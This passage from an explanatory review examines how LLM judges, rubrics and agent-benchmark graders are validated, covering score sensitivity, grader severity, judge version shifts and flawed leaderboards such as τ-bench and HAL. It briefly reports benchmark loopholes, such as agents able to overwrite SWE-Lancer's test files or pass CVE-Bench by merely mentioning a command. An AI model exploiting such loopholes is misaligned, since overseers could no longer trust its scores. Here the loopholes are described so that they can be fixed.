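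Gemini 3.5 Flash may also have reached correct answers by routes that the rubrics didn't anticipate, and some of the accepted answers could be wrong. Diks and colleagues mention both possibilities and think experts would have to review individual trajectories to find out. Very high scores are still useful for choosing which runs to examine first, since about 34% of the runs in the top tenth of rubric scores passed, compared with 5.9% overall. A difference of a few points in the middle of the range means little, because a higher score there didn't consistently mean a better chance of passing.

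### Requiring a rubric to separate better work from worse

Developers can also build a known-groups check into how they write rubrics. *FinProBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this for financial documents such as fund reports. A language model drafts the criteria after reading documents by people in the same occupation, and each rubric must then pass three tests.

1. Automated checks confirm, among other things, that every requirement in the task has a criterion and that a professional's document scores differently from a degraded or model-written version.
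2. Reviewers, who may be experts or language models, apply the rubric to documents of known different quality. They check that it identifies real weaknesses and gives no points for superficial compliance.
3. Two independent graders must reach a kappa of at least 0.75.

Rubrics that fail go back for rewriting. This should catch a rubric that gives every document the same score, but the separation is then circular evidence that the rubric works, as it was for Anand's screened tasks. The agreement gate also revises or removes criteria on which graders disagree, and some of these may describe qualities that are important but hard to judge.

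Wang and colleagues call a human win under a task's own rubric "close to tautological", because that rubric draws on the professional's own document. For their main comparison, they use a general rubric for the occupation, derived from other documents. Under this rubric, the human documents averaged 73.7 out of 100 on 20 tasks, and three agents averaged between 69.6 and 70.3. The 95% intervals overlapped. The human document scored highest on only eight tasks, even though ties counted in its favor.

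A small gap could mean that the rubric misses part of what makes professional work better, or that the agents' work was almost as good. No independent practitioners rated the documents in the study, so there is no way to tell which explanation is right. Testing the rubric on deliberately damaged documents avoids this problem, because the tester knows which version is worse.

Wang and colleagues also tested for omissions, which regrading with the existing criteria cannot reveal. They extracted professional standards from documents that they had not used to write the rubrics, and measured what share of them each rubric covered. In 30 occupations whose documents are common online, rubrics based on professional documents covered 90.7%, and rubrics that a model wrote from the task description alone covered 89.2%. In 27 more specialized occupations, the figures were 99.1% and 78.0%. The test favors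 rubrics based on professional documents, because the standards come from documents of the same types. It still shows that a model working only from a task description can leave out about a fifth of the standards found in specialists' work.

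## Judges that repeat their scores but miss changes in quality

Deliberately damaged texts can test judges as well as rubrics. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) made small edits to scientific claims. Some edits left the claim as well supported as before, and others made it go beyond its evidence. The seven judges they tested rarely changed their verdicts after the harmless edits, but they also usually kept them when the edited claim went beyond its evidence.

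### Two probabilities

Let $J(x)$ be the judge's verdict on a text $x$, and let $T$ be an edit. Chen and colleagues measure

$$S=\Pr[J(x)=J(Tx)]\ \text{ for edits that should not change the verdict},$$

$$R=\Pr[J(x)\ne J(Tx)]\ \text{ for edits that should}.$$

Whether an edit should change the score depends on what the judge is assessing. Making the tone more formal should affect a score for tone but not a score for evidence. The size of the edit is irrelevant, since replacing "some" with "all" can make a true claim false.

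Most tests of judge bias measure $S$, the rate at which a judge keeps its verdict after a harmless edit, such as a change in an answer's format. $S$ alone can't establish anything about $R$, the rate at which the judge changes its verdict after a meaningful edit, because any value of one can occur with any value of the other. A judge that gives every text the same verdict has $S=1$ and $R=0$, and one that changes its verdict after every edit has $S=0$ and $R=1$. Although no real judge works this way, one could in principle produce any other pair of values by keeping its verdict with probability $s$ after a harmless edit and changing it with probability $r$ after a meaningful one. The two rules apply to different edits, so $s$ and $r$ can be set separately.

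A judge that cannot tell the two types of edit apart changes its verdict equally often after both, so $R=1-S$. The amount by which $R$ exceeds $1-S$ therefore measures how well a judge distinguishes them. Averaging $S$ and $R$ doesn't remove the need to report both, because a judge that never changes its verdict and one that always does would both score 0.5.

### Why judges must be compared at the same S

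Suppose judge A changes its verdict after 90% of meaningful edits and 90% of harmless ones, while judge B changes its verdict after 10% of meaningful edits and 5% of harmless ones. A's $R$ is nine times as high as B's, but only B's verdicts depend on whether an edit is meaningful.

Many judges give a numerical score, which a developer turns into a verdict by choosing a cutoff. If the cutoff is higher than any score the judge gives, every text gets the same verdict. A cutoff in the middle of the scores lets both types of edit change more verdicts. Two judges' values of $R$ are therefore comparable only if their cutoffs give them about the same $S$.

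An earlier experiment shows that making a judge's scores more stable can also make it miss more damage. Chen and colleagues write that they know of no previous measurement of $R$ for judges, but Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) had tested both types of edit in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*. They damaged answers in 22 ways, such as changing a number or ignoring an instruction, and also collected 516 altered answers that deserved the same score as the original. When GPT-4 Turbo scored answers with a short explanation, $S$ was 0.71, and $R$ was 0.43 for damage to long-form writing. Adding a rubric raised $S$ to 0.96 but lowered $R$ to 0.15. The excess of $R$ over $1-S$ only fell from 0.14 to 0.11, so on these answers the rubric mainly made the judge less likely to change any score. One likely reason is that the rubric had only three score levels.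 The rubric helped with errors in reasoning, where $R$ fell only from 0.75 to 0.67 and the excess rose from 0.46 to 0.63.

In the same study, Doddapaneni and colleagues found a judge with the opposite problem. When Llama 3 70B could compare each answer with a reference, it withheld full marks from at least 95% of damaged answers in every category, but also from 87% of answers with harmless edits.

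### Seven judges of overstated claims

Chen and colleagues had one language model write the edits and a model from another family check that the facts had stayed the same. Three people then decided which sentence, if either, claimed more than its evidence supported, without knowing which one was the edit. A model making this decision could have missed the same changes as the judges, which would have hidden the judges' errors. In an earlier version of the procedure, a model had to confirm that each edit widened the claim. It rejected all 12 edits in one group that made claims more definite, each time identifying the change but classifying it as unimportant.

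The annotators labeled 478 pairs of sentences. Chen and colleagues kept 246 of the 288 edits meant to overstate a claim, and 96 of the 190 meant to be harmless. They excluded both types of harmless edit that added length, because the annotators disagreed too often about whether the extra words changed the claim. $S$ therefore covers only formatting, tone and the order of clauses. It does not measure whether judges change their verdict when a sentence is padded, although sensitivity to padding is one of their best-known weaknesses.

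For each judge, Chen and colleagues chose a cutoff that kept $S$ at 0.90 or higher. The table also shows how often each judge gave the same score when it rescored the same text at temperature 0.

| Judge | Same score when repeated | S | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 0.917 | 0.561 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 83% | 0.906 | 0.447 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 0.968 | 0.408 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 96% | 0.958 | 0.309 |
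| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 68% | 0.906 | 0.245 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 98% | 0.979 | 0.168 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 97% | 0.979 | 0.093 |
| Average | | 0.945 | 0.319 |

On average, the judges changed their verdicts after about 32% of meaningful edits and 5.5% of harmless ones, so they missed about two thirds of the meaningful edits. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive judge and the least likely to repeat its exact score. Llama 4 Scout almost always repeated its score but missed 91% of the meaningful edits. A developer who chose a judge for its repeatability would have preferred Llama.

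The match on $S$ is only approximate, and the judges with the lowest $R$ also had the highest $S$, so stricter matching would probably narrow the differences between judges. The test was also harder for the judges than for the annotators, because the annotators compared the two sentences side by side, while the judges seem to have scored each sentence separately. Chen and colleagues also kept only the meaningful edits that most annotators had recognized, so people would do well on these edits almost by definition.

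Chen and colleagues report only pooled results for the four domains they studied, and every edit concerns overstated claims. The average $R$ of 0.319 is therefore a poor guide to how often a judge would detect a different kind of flaw, such as a bug in a program.

### Wider claims and firmer claims

If a paper claims that a method may improve performance in this basin, changing "this basin" to "all basins" widens the claim's *scope*, the range of cases it covers. Deleting "may" strengthens its *commitment*, how definitely it asserts the improvement. $R$ averaged 0.383 for edits that widened scope and 0.262 for edits that strengthened commitment, a difference of 0.121 (95% interval 0.052 to 0.189). $R$ was higher for scope edits with all seven judges, although the difference for Llama 4 Scout was only 0.003.

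That interval reflects uncertainty about the choice of sentences, but the comparison also depends on the choice of edits. There were only four types of scope edit and three of commitment edit, and the detection rates of the two groups overlapped. Judges noticed 37.9% of the commitment edits that deleted a finding's conditions, but only 29.9% of the scope edits that widened the population. If we treat the edit types as samples from two larger groups, the group averages differ by about 0.11, with a standard error of 0.06. With so few types, that isn't enough to show that judges would also be worse at noticing other commitment edits.

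Judges detected only 21.0% of deleted hedges, the lowest rate for any edit. If a developer trained a model to add "may" where the evidence is weak, these judges would often miss the improvement.

Chen and colleagues also state in the abstract that asking a model to be accurate affects scope and commitment in opposite ways, but they did not run that experiment. They also did not test their prediction that combining several judges, or several calls to one judge, would raise $S$ without raising $R$.

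### Test sets whose labels can be guessed from surface features

Developers usually check a judge by comparing its choices with the labels in a public test set. Chen and colleagues tested how many of these labels a program could predict without judging quality. They trained simple classifiers on only an answer's length, counts of features such as punctuation and digits, or short sequences of characters, and left out the question.

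The task in four of the five public sets is to pick the better of two answers, so guessing would be right half the time. The best classifiers were right 54.7% of the time on RM-Bench, 62.4% on RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 67.4% on human votes from MT-Bench. RewardBench limited the length of the preferred answers so that judges wouldn't gain by favoring long ones. This reversed the shortcut, and always choosing the shorter answer was right 59.7% of the time.

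Agreement with such labels is weak evidence because part of it is available without any understanding of the answers. Chen and colleagues propose reporting the room that remains, which they call *validation power*:

$$VP=a_{\text{people}}-a_{\text{surface}},$$

where $a_{\text{people}}$ is how well people agree with the labels and $a_{\text{surface}}$ is how well the best surface classifier does, both corrected for chance. Suppose people agree with 80% of a set's labels and a surface classifier with 67%. A judge that agrees with 70% is only 3 points above the classifier. A judge that agrees with 78% must be using something else as well, or a better shortcut. In one of the group's own earlier datasets, where the labels followed from how the answers had been generated, surface classifiers were right on 99.6% of pairs. Even perfect agreement there would show almost nothing.

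These results don't show that judges use the shortcuts. The classifiers learned from other examples in the same test set, and they did much worse when trained on one set and tested on another. Character sequences can also reveal words, so not everything the classifiers pick up is superficial. People may also have good reasons to prefer longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no bias toward long answers in their 21 judges. A judge without that bias can still be hard to validate, because the labels are partly predictable from length.

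### Essay graders that agree on order but not on scores

Agreement can also hide differences in how harshly graders score. A grader's *severity* is how far its scores fall below a reference on average. Education researchers have long measured severity in human graders, and *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applied their methods to 12 language models in a preregistered study. The models graded 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000, and 11 of them also graded 1,400 English essays. Each model graded each essay at least three times.

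On the Portuguese essays, the correlation between each of the 12 models' scores and the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56. But on average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points higher than people did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower. Correlation doesn't reflect these differences, because adding a constant to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. If people give three essays 500, 600 and 700, a grader that gives 530, 630 and 730 and one that gives 311, 411 and 511 both correlate perfectly with the human scores.

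The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, so they are not an ideal standard, but the 219-point difference between models doesn't depend on them. On the English essays, the average scores of two trained graders differed by no more than 1% of the scale, whereas the models' averages differed by 15 to 33%. Which models were strictest in English depended a good deal on the rubric's wording.

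If a judge is equally harsh on every answer, the harshness cancels out when it compares two systems, but it matters when a score has to reach a fixed threshold. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the Portuguese essays passed when humans scored them but failed when Amazon's Nova Lite did. Using 100 human-scored essays to correct Nova Lite's average score reduced that share to 10%, but the share that wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%.

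### What averaging repeated calls can fix

The typical error of a score averaged over $k$ calls can be split into three parts:

$$RMSE^2=b^2+\sigma_d^2+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{k}.$$

$RMSE$ is the root mean square error, $b$ is the judge's average offset, $\sigma_d^2$ is the variance of the judge's disagreements with the human scores on individual essays that persist across calls, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance between calls. Making more calls reduces only the last term.

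Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an error of 243 points when Sunkavalli averaged three calls. The variance between calls, averaged over all the models, was 1,877, or a standard deviation of 43 points. If Sonnet's variance was typical, averaging an unlimited number of calls would lower its error only to $\sqrt{243^2-1877/3}\approx242$. Removing its 189-point offset would lower the error to $\sqrt{243^2-189^2}\approx153$. Much of the remaining error comes from disagreement about particular essays, including mistakes in the human scores.

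Nine of the 12 models needed only one call per essay to reach a reliability of 0.80, and the other three needed two. This reliability measures only how consistently a model scores the same essay. Sunkavalli had predicted that the best model would be at least as accurate as a second trained grader, but with scores averaged over three calls, this was true for only one of the four sets of English essays.

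Human-scored essays helped more than extra calls. Correcting each model's average using ten such essays lowered the typical error across models from 191 to 167 points, and using 100 lowered it to 160. A single correction can't remove all the error, because on some sets of essays the models scored weak essays more generously than strong ones.

### When the judge is upgraded

All five changes of version in the study moved scores by more than chance could explain.

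| Change of judge | Average change in score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A school that replaced Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 as its essay grader would see its average score fall by 133 points, 13% of the scale, even if the essays were as good as before. A developer tracking a system over several months could mistake such a change for a change in the system's quality. All the models ran on one commercial service, so part of each change may come from the service's software instead of the model.

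In four of the five cases, upgrading the judge changed its agreement with human scores as well as its severity, though Sunkavalli had predicted that agreement would stay about the same. Monitoring agreement can therefore reveal a large change in the judge, but not how many points to correct its scores by. Having both versions score the same 20 essays would detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point change reliably would take about 100 essays.

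A newer judge isn't necessarily better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared Qwen3 judges of increasing size and successive releases of MiniMax. Only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters in Qwen3 robustly improved on the previous judge.

An upgrade can make a judge look more stable by making it less informative. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compared the scores that old and new versions of judges gave the same proposals, some of which had defects that reviewers had confirmed. After the upgrade from Mistral 3.1 to 3.2, a single value accounted for 93% of the judge's scores. At that concentration, the scores of two proposals chosen at random would match at least 86% of the time ($0.93^2\approx0.86$).

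### A reliability coefficient that mostly describes the answers

Some reliability statistics don't even require repeated scores. KR-20, named after Kuder and Richardson, uses one set of yes-or-no verdicts on $K$ criteria:

$$\text{KR-20}=\frac{K}{K-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right),$$

where $p_j$ is the share of answers marked as meeting criterion $j$, and $s^2$ is the variance of the total scores. If the criteria are unrelated, $s^2$ is about equal to the sum above it and KR-20 is near zero. If answers that meet one criterion tend to meet the others, the totals vary more and KR-20 rises. The formula has no separate term for the judge's errors.

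In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) built short science answers from known statements, so the correct verdict on each of ten checklist items was certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged 210 answers and returned usable verdicts for 180. KR-20, a reliability coefficient, was 0.5223 for its verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A developer who took 0.52 as the judge's reliability might reject it, even though a perfect judge would have scored almost the same.

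KR-20 mostly reflects how much the answers differ in completeness. Zhu's simulations fixed the share of wrong verdicts at 4.72%, the same as the real judge's. KR-20 was 0.01 when every answer had the same chance of meeting each criterion, and 0.68 when those chances ranged from 10% to 90%. Judge errors can also raise or lower KR-20. Random errors at the real judge's rates would have lowered it to about 0.47, but the real judge's errors clustered in certain answers, which raised it again. The close match between 0.5223 and 0.5231 is therefore partly a coincidence.

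Comparing the judge's verdicts with the correct ones is more useful, because it shows that the judge was too lenient. It accepted 10.4% of the statements that were missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a developer could start by rewriting those five.

### What remains open for agent trajectories

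A judge of an agent's work may never see the part that went wrong. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer-support desk and inserted single faults into correct runs. One fault was to issue a refund without checking that the customer was eligible, which left the final reply unchanged. Each faulty run has a clean version for comparison, so the judge's ability to detect a fault is

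$$\Delta=\text{share of faulty runs flagged}-\text{share of their clean versions flagged}.$$

Like the excess of $R$ over $1-S$, $\Delta$ is zero for a judge that can't tell faulty runs from clean ones. A Qwen2.5 judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34 to 76% of faults in the four categories that left the reply unchanged. It flagged the clean versions just as often, so $\Delta$ was zero. Without the clean versions, its results would have looked like partial success. When the same model saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 clean runs. A smaller Llama judge flagged 99% of all the faults, but also every clean run.

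The step-by-step judge had access to everything but did not check all of it. Fifty faulty runs ended with an invented promise to the customer, in one of four wordings. The judge caught one wording in all eight runs where it appeared, but caught the other three in only one of 42 runs. A majority vote over three calls brought no measurable improvement, because in most of the missed cases none of the three calls had flagged the run. This result fits Chen and colleagues' untested prediction, but it comes from only one judge in one simulated setting.

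Inserted faults may also be easier to notice than an agent's own mistakes. The step-by-step judge caught 44 of 50 runs that Mohammadi had cut short. When a model worked as the support agent in 60 runs, a rule-based check found that 13 had stopped too early. The judge, applied later with the same instructions, flagged only six of those 13. Several of the runs it missed ended with a reply that sounded as if the problem had been solved.

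Measuring $S$ and $R$ for trajectories also requires deciding which edits should matter. Chen and colleagues' annotators couldn't agree on whether extra words changed a single sentence, and it may be harder to say whether an unnecessary database lookup makes a long run worse. *BabelJudge* (2026) avoids this question by starting from a correct trajectory and damaging it in nine ways. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026) changes a simulated environment, replays the same actions and uses the simulator to confirm that the task now fails. Another edit in that paper removes early evidence but leaves the task successful. These methods can show that a trajectory is wrong or has failed, but not which of two successful ones is better.

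Testing a judge on few clean runs also leaves its false-alarm rate uncertain. Finding no false alarms in 100 clean runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of an agent's real runs were faulty, almost half of the step-by-step judge's flags would be false alarms. Comparing several judges of trajectories at the same $S$ would require many more than 100 clean runs.

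## Agent benchmarks whose graders make the same error every time

Many agent benchmarks use a program instead of a judge to check the result, for example by comparing a database with the correct one. The program always gives the same result the same verdict, which removes one source of noise. But if its rule is wrong, it repeats the error in every run, and averaging more runs doesn't remove it. An error that affects one system more than another can create a gap between systems that are equally good.

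### An agent that does nothing

τ-bench tests customer-service agents with simulated customers of an airline and a shop. The agent can look up and change records in a database, and a program compares the final database with the correct one. Some customers ask for things that the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the correct final database is the unchanged one. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks were of this kind. An agent that sends only empty replies never changes the database, so it passes all of them. It scored 38% on the airline tasks without looking up a single ticket, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%.

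Repeating the test would not have exposed the grader's error, because an agent that does nothing scores 38% every time. Comparing known groups exposed it only because one group was an agent that does nothing, which any working agent should beat. A comparison of two real models might have come out as expected despite the error.

The score combines two abilities. If $p$ is the share of possible requests that an agent completes and $r$ is the share of impossible ones on which it leaves the database alone, then

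$$\text{score}=0.62\,p+0.38\,r.$$

An agent that does nothing ($p=0$, $r=1$) scores 38%, the same as an agent that completes 61% of the possible requests but also grants every forbidden one ($p=0.61$, $r=0$). Reporting $p$ and $r$ separately would distinguish them.

Zhu and colleagues name two conditions a benchmark must meet. *Task validity* means that an agent can succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to test. *Outcome validity* means that the grader reports a success if and only if the agent has succeeded. Suppose the sales task from the first section came with a file containing the corrected total. An agent could copy the total without finding the mistake, so task validity would fail. If the grader accepted any report that mentioned the right number somewhere, outcome validity would fail.

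Task validity and outcome validity can be hard to separate. Zhu and colleagues use the do-nothing agent as an example of poor task validity, but they also list the flaw under their checks for outcome validity. Developers could fix it either by giving the agent something to do in every task or by having the grader check that the agent explained its refusal.

Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks and found that seven had flaws in task validity and seven had flaws in outcome validity. The flaws did not always raise scores.

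| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (programming) | Agents could overwrite the test files | An agent could score 100% without solving any task |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests varied the numbers in the inputs but not their shape or memory layout | Correctness about 31 points too high |
| OSWorld (browser tasks) | Websites had changed since the benchmark's release | One agent's score 28 points too low |

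These results describe the benchmarks as they were in July 2025. Zhu and colleagues repaired one other benchmark themselves, CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack web applications. In one type of attack, a hidden command makes the database pause, and the length of the delay reveals information. The grader only searched the database's log for the pause command, so an agent could pass by including the command anywhere, even if it never ran. This error had raised scores by 32.5 points.

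*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) reports that τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, has revised the grading criteria of 14 of its 50 airline tasks. But another leaderboard Liu examined uses the original τ-bench, and there an agent could still pass some tasks by leaving the database unchanged.

### Runs that never reached the grader

That leaderboard is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs the same models with different scaffolds. On τ-bench's airline tasks, it compared Tool-Calling, a scaffold written for the benchmark, with its own general-purpose scaffold, the Generalist. Liu examined the 41 tasks whose correct solution involves reading or changing the database. Across the nine models that HAL had run with both scaffolds, the Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling. A reader could conclude that general-purpose agents do much worse on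 specialized work.

The real cause was how the conversations ended. τ-bench grades a run only if the agent calls a tool that ends the conversation, such as a transfer to a human, or if the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist usually finished its work, sent a closing message and exited. The customer hadn't asked for this message and usually didn't reply with the stop signal, so the grader never compared the databases and HAL recorded the run as a failure. τ-bench graded 98% of Tool-Calling's runs but only 51% of the Generalist's.

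Liu graded the missing runs by replaying the agents' saved actions and applying the benchmark's own rule, without rerunning any model. The Generalist's accuracy over all its runs on the 41 tasks rose from 30% to 43%. Among the nine models run with both scaffolds, the gap between the two scaffolds closed to a tie.

Most of the gain came from tasks that only require reading the database, which the rule passes whenever the database is unchanged. Tool-Calling's runs had already benefited from the same rule, so the corrected comparison is fairer. However, the rule is lenient, and the size of the correction depends on it. On tasks that require a change to the database, the Generalist's accuracy rose from 28% to 33%. All 23 newly passing runs on those tasks contained the required change, so HAL had recorded solved tasks as failures.

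To check the method, Liu also replayed runs that already had grades. The replay reproduced 97% of Tool-Calling's results and 84% of the Generalist's. Nearly all of the Generalist's mismatches were passes that became failures in the replay, so the corrected 43% is more likely to be too low than too high.

| Model | Tool-Calling, regraded | Generalist, published | Generalist, all runs graded |
|---|---|---|---|
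| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 52% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 37% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 34% | 43% |
| o3 | 49% | 20% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 32% |

The Generalist still trails with seven of the nine models, compared with eight before. Each of its figures comes from about 40 to 80 runs, so a difference of a few points means little. The scaffolds also differ in their step limits and how the agent gets the airline's rules, so a tie between them doesn't isolate the effect of being general-purpose.

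### How more data makes a false gap look certain

Suppose agents A and B each solve half of all tasks. The grader scores all of A's runs but only 60% of B's, regardless of whether B solved the task, and counts the rest as failures. A's expected score is 50% and B's is $0.6\times50\%=30\%$, a gap of 20 points between agents whose true success rates are equal.

If each agent attempts its own random sample of $n$ tasks once, the standard error of the gap is

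$$SE_{\text{gap}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5+0.3\times0.7}{n}}.$$

When the scores come out at their expected values, the intervals are as follows.

| Tasks per agent | Gap in scores | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 points | −1 to 41 |
| 100 | 20 points | 7 to 33 |
| 1,000 | 20 points | 16 to 24 |
| 10,000 | 20 points | 19 to 21 |

With 40 tasks, the interval just includes the true gap of zero. A developer who found this inconclusive and collected more data would grow surer of a false conclusion.

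This metric would also pass the two popular checks. Its scores would be stable over repeated rounds, and they would still separate a stronger model from a weaker one. If a better model raised B's true success rate from 50% to 70%, B's score would rise from 30% to 42%.

In this example, dividing B's score by its graded fraction gives its true success rate, because $30\%/0.6=50\%$. This works only if graded and ungraded runs succeed at the same rate. For HAL's Generalist, the same division would give $30\%/0.51\approx59\%$, far above the 43% that Liu found. If the 51% also holds for the 41 tasks, the graded runs passed about 59% of the time and the ungraded runs only about 27%. A reader who knew the graded fraction but couldn't grade the missing runs could only have placed the Generalist's accuracy between 30%, if all the missing runs failed, and 79%, if they all passed.

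### Errors in costs, records and regrading

HAL also overstated many costs. When one layer of software passed a model call to another, the logging software recorded the call twice, and HAL added up both records. The listed cost was exactly double the true cost in 70 of 134 logged results and correct in 46. One result listed at $149.98 had cost $74.99. Because the error didn't affect all results equally, it changes which agents look economical.

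HAL's saved records also mixed the agents' actions with the grader's. The grader finds the correct final database by carrying out the correct solution in the agent's environment, which adds the grader's steps to the agent's list of actions. Liu found the grader's steps in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent had used no tools, but the list contained the complete correct solution. A judge that relied on such a record would give the agent credit for the grader's work. Liu's first audit missed 73 graded runs because it checked for the grader's actions only at the end of each record.

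Regrading old runs with new software caused other errors on τ²-bench. An announced correction to its banking tasks moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. The revised airline criteria changed 77 of 800 verdicts in four older files and reversed the order of two models, but the release notes contained no warning that old and new scores weren't comparable. On the telecom tasks, the regrading software misidentified one type of agent and rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools. It printed warnings but still produced scores, which were 59 to 82 points too low in the four affected files. Grading repeatedly with one version of a grader, as in the rubric studies, cannot reveal differences between versions.

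HAL's maintainers confirmed the three errors in their data within five weeks. By 3 November 2026, they had marked the Generalist's scores as a lower bound and added a warning about costs, but they had not changed the published figures. The fix for the telecom error was still waiting for approval.

Liu proposes several checks that take little effort. A leaderboard should publish the share of runs that reached the grader and count each model call once. Its records should show whether the agent, the simulated customer or the grader took each action. It should list the grader version with every score and, after a regrade, the verdicts that changed. Maintainers should also include a list of known errors in the downloadable data, because a warning on a website doesn't reach people who already have a copy.

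These checks would not have caught τ-bench's free passes, because the grader scored those runs as its rule required, but running a do-nothing agent does catch them. Zhu and colleagues also recommend running an automatic solver that carries out the correct solution, to confirm that the task is set up correctly. A solver that ended its conversations in the expected way would not have exposed the Generalist's missing grades, so a benchmark needs all three kinds of check.

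Adding more graders would not correct a distortion in the conversations, because every grader would read the same ones. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an experiment on τ-bench's shop tasks in which success rates varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer.

### A judge whose errors depended on the comparison

Uniform harshness cancels out when two systems are compared, but a judge's errors don't if the difference between the systems changes how often the judge makes them. A preprint from June 2026 may have had this problem. It compared ways for three agents to share information while planning a trip, and reported that the rate of false claims rose from 0.49 to 0.66 when every agent saw its teammates' messages. This looked like an error spreading through the team.

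*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026), the November version of the same paper, withdraws that interpretation. The booking agent had instructions that named the wrong destination. If the planner wrote that the booking agent had chosen Lisbon but the customer wanted Barcelona, it was reporting the booking agent's error. A judge that flags any statement in conflict with the facts would count that report as a false claim by the planner. Agents that see more of their teammates' messages have more errors to report, so the judge flags them more often.

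The original runs had not kept the agents' messages, so Rodrigues rescored a later, unpublished version of the experiment. There, the original judge had flagged 28.9% of facts without sharing and 55.4% with it. Three new judges from different companies decided, for each of six facts, whether a message asserted a wrong value or only attributed one to someone else. The increase in mentions of wrong values then splits into two parts:

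$$\underbrace{+20.0}_{\text{mentioned}}=\underbrace{-2.1}_{\text{asserted}}+\underbrace{22.0}_{\text{attributed}}\ \text{percentage points, allowing for rounding.}$$

The 95% interval for the asserted part runs from −4.6 to +0.4 points, so there was no sign that sharing messages made agents adopt false claims. When messages were shared, 49 of 50 messages from the planner and the advisor attributed the wrong destination to someone else, and none asserted it.

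Reports alone could produce an effect of this size. The planner and the advisor wrote five of the eight messages scored in each trial. The wrong destination also came with a wrong airport, so a report could trigger flags on two of the six facts. If all five messages reported both, the flagged share would rise by $\frac{5}{8}\times\frac{2}{6}$, or 20.8 percentage points. Their reports of these two facts actually added 20.4 points. Running more trials would have measured this false effect more precisely without removing it.

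No person has checked the new labels yet, and the result with sharing rests on only ten trials. In 40 new trials of each condition, agents who shared messages asserted wrong values 5.1 points less often when two judges had to agree, but 1.6 points more often when one judge was enough. It is therefore still unclear whether sharing slightly raises or lowers the number of false claims. Mentions of wrong values rose under both rules.

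### The same code scored by tests and by reviewers

Automated tests of code have a similar limitation, because they always miss qualities they don't check. In an experiment described in its *Research Update* of August 2025, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet work on 18 issues from two large software projects. The projects' own developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours per issue. The agent's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR's staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 issues and judged none *mergeable*, meaning good enough to add to the project without substantial further work.

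Only four of the 15 attempts had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one didn't work correctly despite passing. METR estimated that these four would take a person 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the time the original work had taken. Because the sample is so small, finding none mergeable among the 15 is compatible with a true mergeable rate of up to 22%, and finding none among the four that passed is compatible with a rate of up to 60%. Both projects also have unusually high standards, and the reviewers didn't work on them.

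METR (2026) addressed several of these weaknesses. Four active maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches that five models, released between mid-2024 and late 2025, had written for 95 SWE-bench Verified issues. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and weren't told whether a person or a model had written each patch. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human-written patches, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. For example, a model with a 34% merge rate gets an adjusted rate of 50%. Even after this adjustment, merge rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than test scores, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

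OpenAI warns that tests may also reject valid solutions, because developers write them to check one particular change. METR found such a rejection on only one of 27 issues for which maintainers reviewed failing patches, so these errors explain little of the difference here.

METR doesn't treat the gap as a basic limit on what the models can do, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The gap is also not an estimate for current models, because the newest model in the follow-up was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), describes rapid progress since then.

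The gap between test results and maintainers' judgments also affects comparisons between models, because it differed from model to model. GPT-5's patches had considerably more code quality problems than those of Anthropic's recent models. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which the tests barely measure. Comparing those two models by test results alone would miss much of the progress that the maintainers saw.

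## How to decide which models count as stronger

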